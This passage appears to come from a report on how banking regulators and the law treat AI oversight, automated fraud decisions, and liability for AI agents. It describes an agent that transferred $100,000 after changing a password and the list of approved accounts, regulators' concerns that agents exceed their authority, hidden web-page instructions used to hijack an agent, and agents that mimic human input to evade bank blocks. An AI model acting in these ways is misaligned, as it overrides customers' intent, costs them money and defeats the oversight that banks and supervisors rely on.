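Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. Under provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026, firms may generally make significant automated decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The firm must tell the customer about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the firm cannot avoid these safeguards by having someone click "approve" without considering the case.

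A bank in Britain can now automate more of its fraud decisions, but must have someone available to reconsider them. It may not be able to tell the customer everything, because it is a crime to reveal a suspicious activity report in a way likely to harm an investigation.

### The AI Act and its exception for fraud

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Firms that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties requires a person to approve each decision.

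These duties do not apply to much of the AI used in investment and fraud detection. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud and does not include trading. A bank's loan-scoring model would therefore need Article 14 oversight, while the fraud model that blocks its customers' payments normally would not, even though a frozen account can do more immediate harm than a refused loan.

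The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even a credit-scoring system is therefore not yet subject to Article 14. The GDPR already applies to automated decisions about customers and has no general exception for fraud detection.

### What supervisors said about agents in 2026

American bank supervisors replaced their guidance on statistical models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

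A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. If a conventional model scores a payment and an AI agent decides whether to release it, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which may include the points system at Bank of America.

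In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners that does cover agents. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the US government's new term for AI. It focuses most on a system's consequences and autonomy, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. Systems that release fraud holds are among those likely to get closer scrutiny.

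The OCC's framework covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Either may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action, which is a better standard than only requiring somebody to look. Greenberg Traurig adds that large volumes of approvals can weaken oversight. The framework creates no new duties, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

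Supervisors can still put pressure on banks without new rules. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, says that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have been questioning banks about their agents. They ask what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the bank can shut the system down. A bank that cannot answer these questions well may have trouble with its next examination.

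FINRA, which oversees American brokers, took a similar approach in its 2026 oversight report. It warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, but did not say that every trade needs one.

### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them. It argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. They also let the leaders who chose a system, and the companies that sold it, shift the blame for its failures to front-line staff.

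Fraud analysts could easily end up in this position. Suppose a bank gives an analyst 40 seconds per payment and a score she cannot examine, and she approves a fraudulent payment. The bank's records will show that she made the decision, although her managers chose the software, the threshold and the size of the queue. Han argues that if reviewers cannot follow or reproduce an AI agent's decision, their approval becomes "performative". Updates from the model's supplier can create this problem even if the bank changes nothing.

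Supporters of personal responsibility can reply that without it, nobody has enough reason to control the system. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the manager who saved money by cutting reviews may already have received a bonus. If the law holds the person who controls the budget and the thresholds responsible, she has a reason to check whether the reviewers can do their jobs. Under Britain's regime for senior managers, which works roughly this way, regulators can punish a manager for a breach in her area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

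Green's argument is strongest against making a junior reviewer approve each decision, while the reply supports holding a senior manager responsible for the whole system. The two are compatible, and both count against a rule that only requires somebody to click a button. But holding a senior manager responsible also has a weakness, because she may try to avoid blame by citing the junior reviewers as proof that she took reasonable steps.

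Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they must justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. For a bank, that evidence could include the share of planted frauds that its analysts catch. If regulators expected senior managers to know this number, the managers could not rely on reviewers who miss half of the planted frauds. Neither Green's argument nor the reply includes a test of whether firms would have fewer failures under such a rule.

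### When a customer's own agent exceeds its authority

Firms are usually responsible for their own agents, but responsibility is less clear when the agent belongs to a customer. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) describes an agent that transferred $100,000 from a customer's account without her full approval, after setting a new password and changing which accounts were approved for transfers. Regulation E, the US rule on unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, assumes that a "person" made the transfer. Jones Walker says it is therefore often hard to determine who is legally responsible.

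The existing rule still gives some idea of who might lose the money. If a thief stole the customer's password and she reported it within two business days, she would normally lose no more than $50. But if she gave the password to a friend who then took more than she allowed, she would bear the whole loss under the official commentary on Regulation E, unless she had already told the bank that the friend was no longer authorised.

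A court could treat the agent like that friend, or as a tool the customer used to make the transfer herself. She would probably lose the $100,000 either way, so when an agent merely goes beyond its instructions, the law may be less uncertain than it looks. The customer would have a better case if a criminal had taken control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page it read. She could then argue that a thief made the transfer. She might also argue that she never gave the agent the new password, because the agent created it.

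British banks must generally refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. Whether handing a password to an AI agent is gross negligence may depend on what the bank and the agent's maker told the customer.

Bankers disagree about how far their responsibility goes. In *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*, Mathur reports that Ramesh Lakshminarayanan of India's HDFC Bank expects responsibility for whatever an agent does to "finally come back to the bank". Sameer Shetty of Axis Bank said it was less clear how banks should manage agents that use customers' credentials. Several large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citi, are blocking customers' agents, according to Jones Walker. But the agents can be hard to detect because some imitate human typing and clicking.

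The customer may have accepted terms that limit the liability of the agent's maker. The EU's new product liability directive applies to software sold from 9 December 2026, but it does not cover purely financial losses.

Investors have less protection than bank customers because Regulation E does not cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If a customer connects an agent to her brokerage account and it buys the wrong shares, she will depend mainly on her contracts with the broker and the agent's maker. A separate account with a small balance, such as Robinhood provides, may protect her better than either contract.
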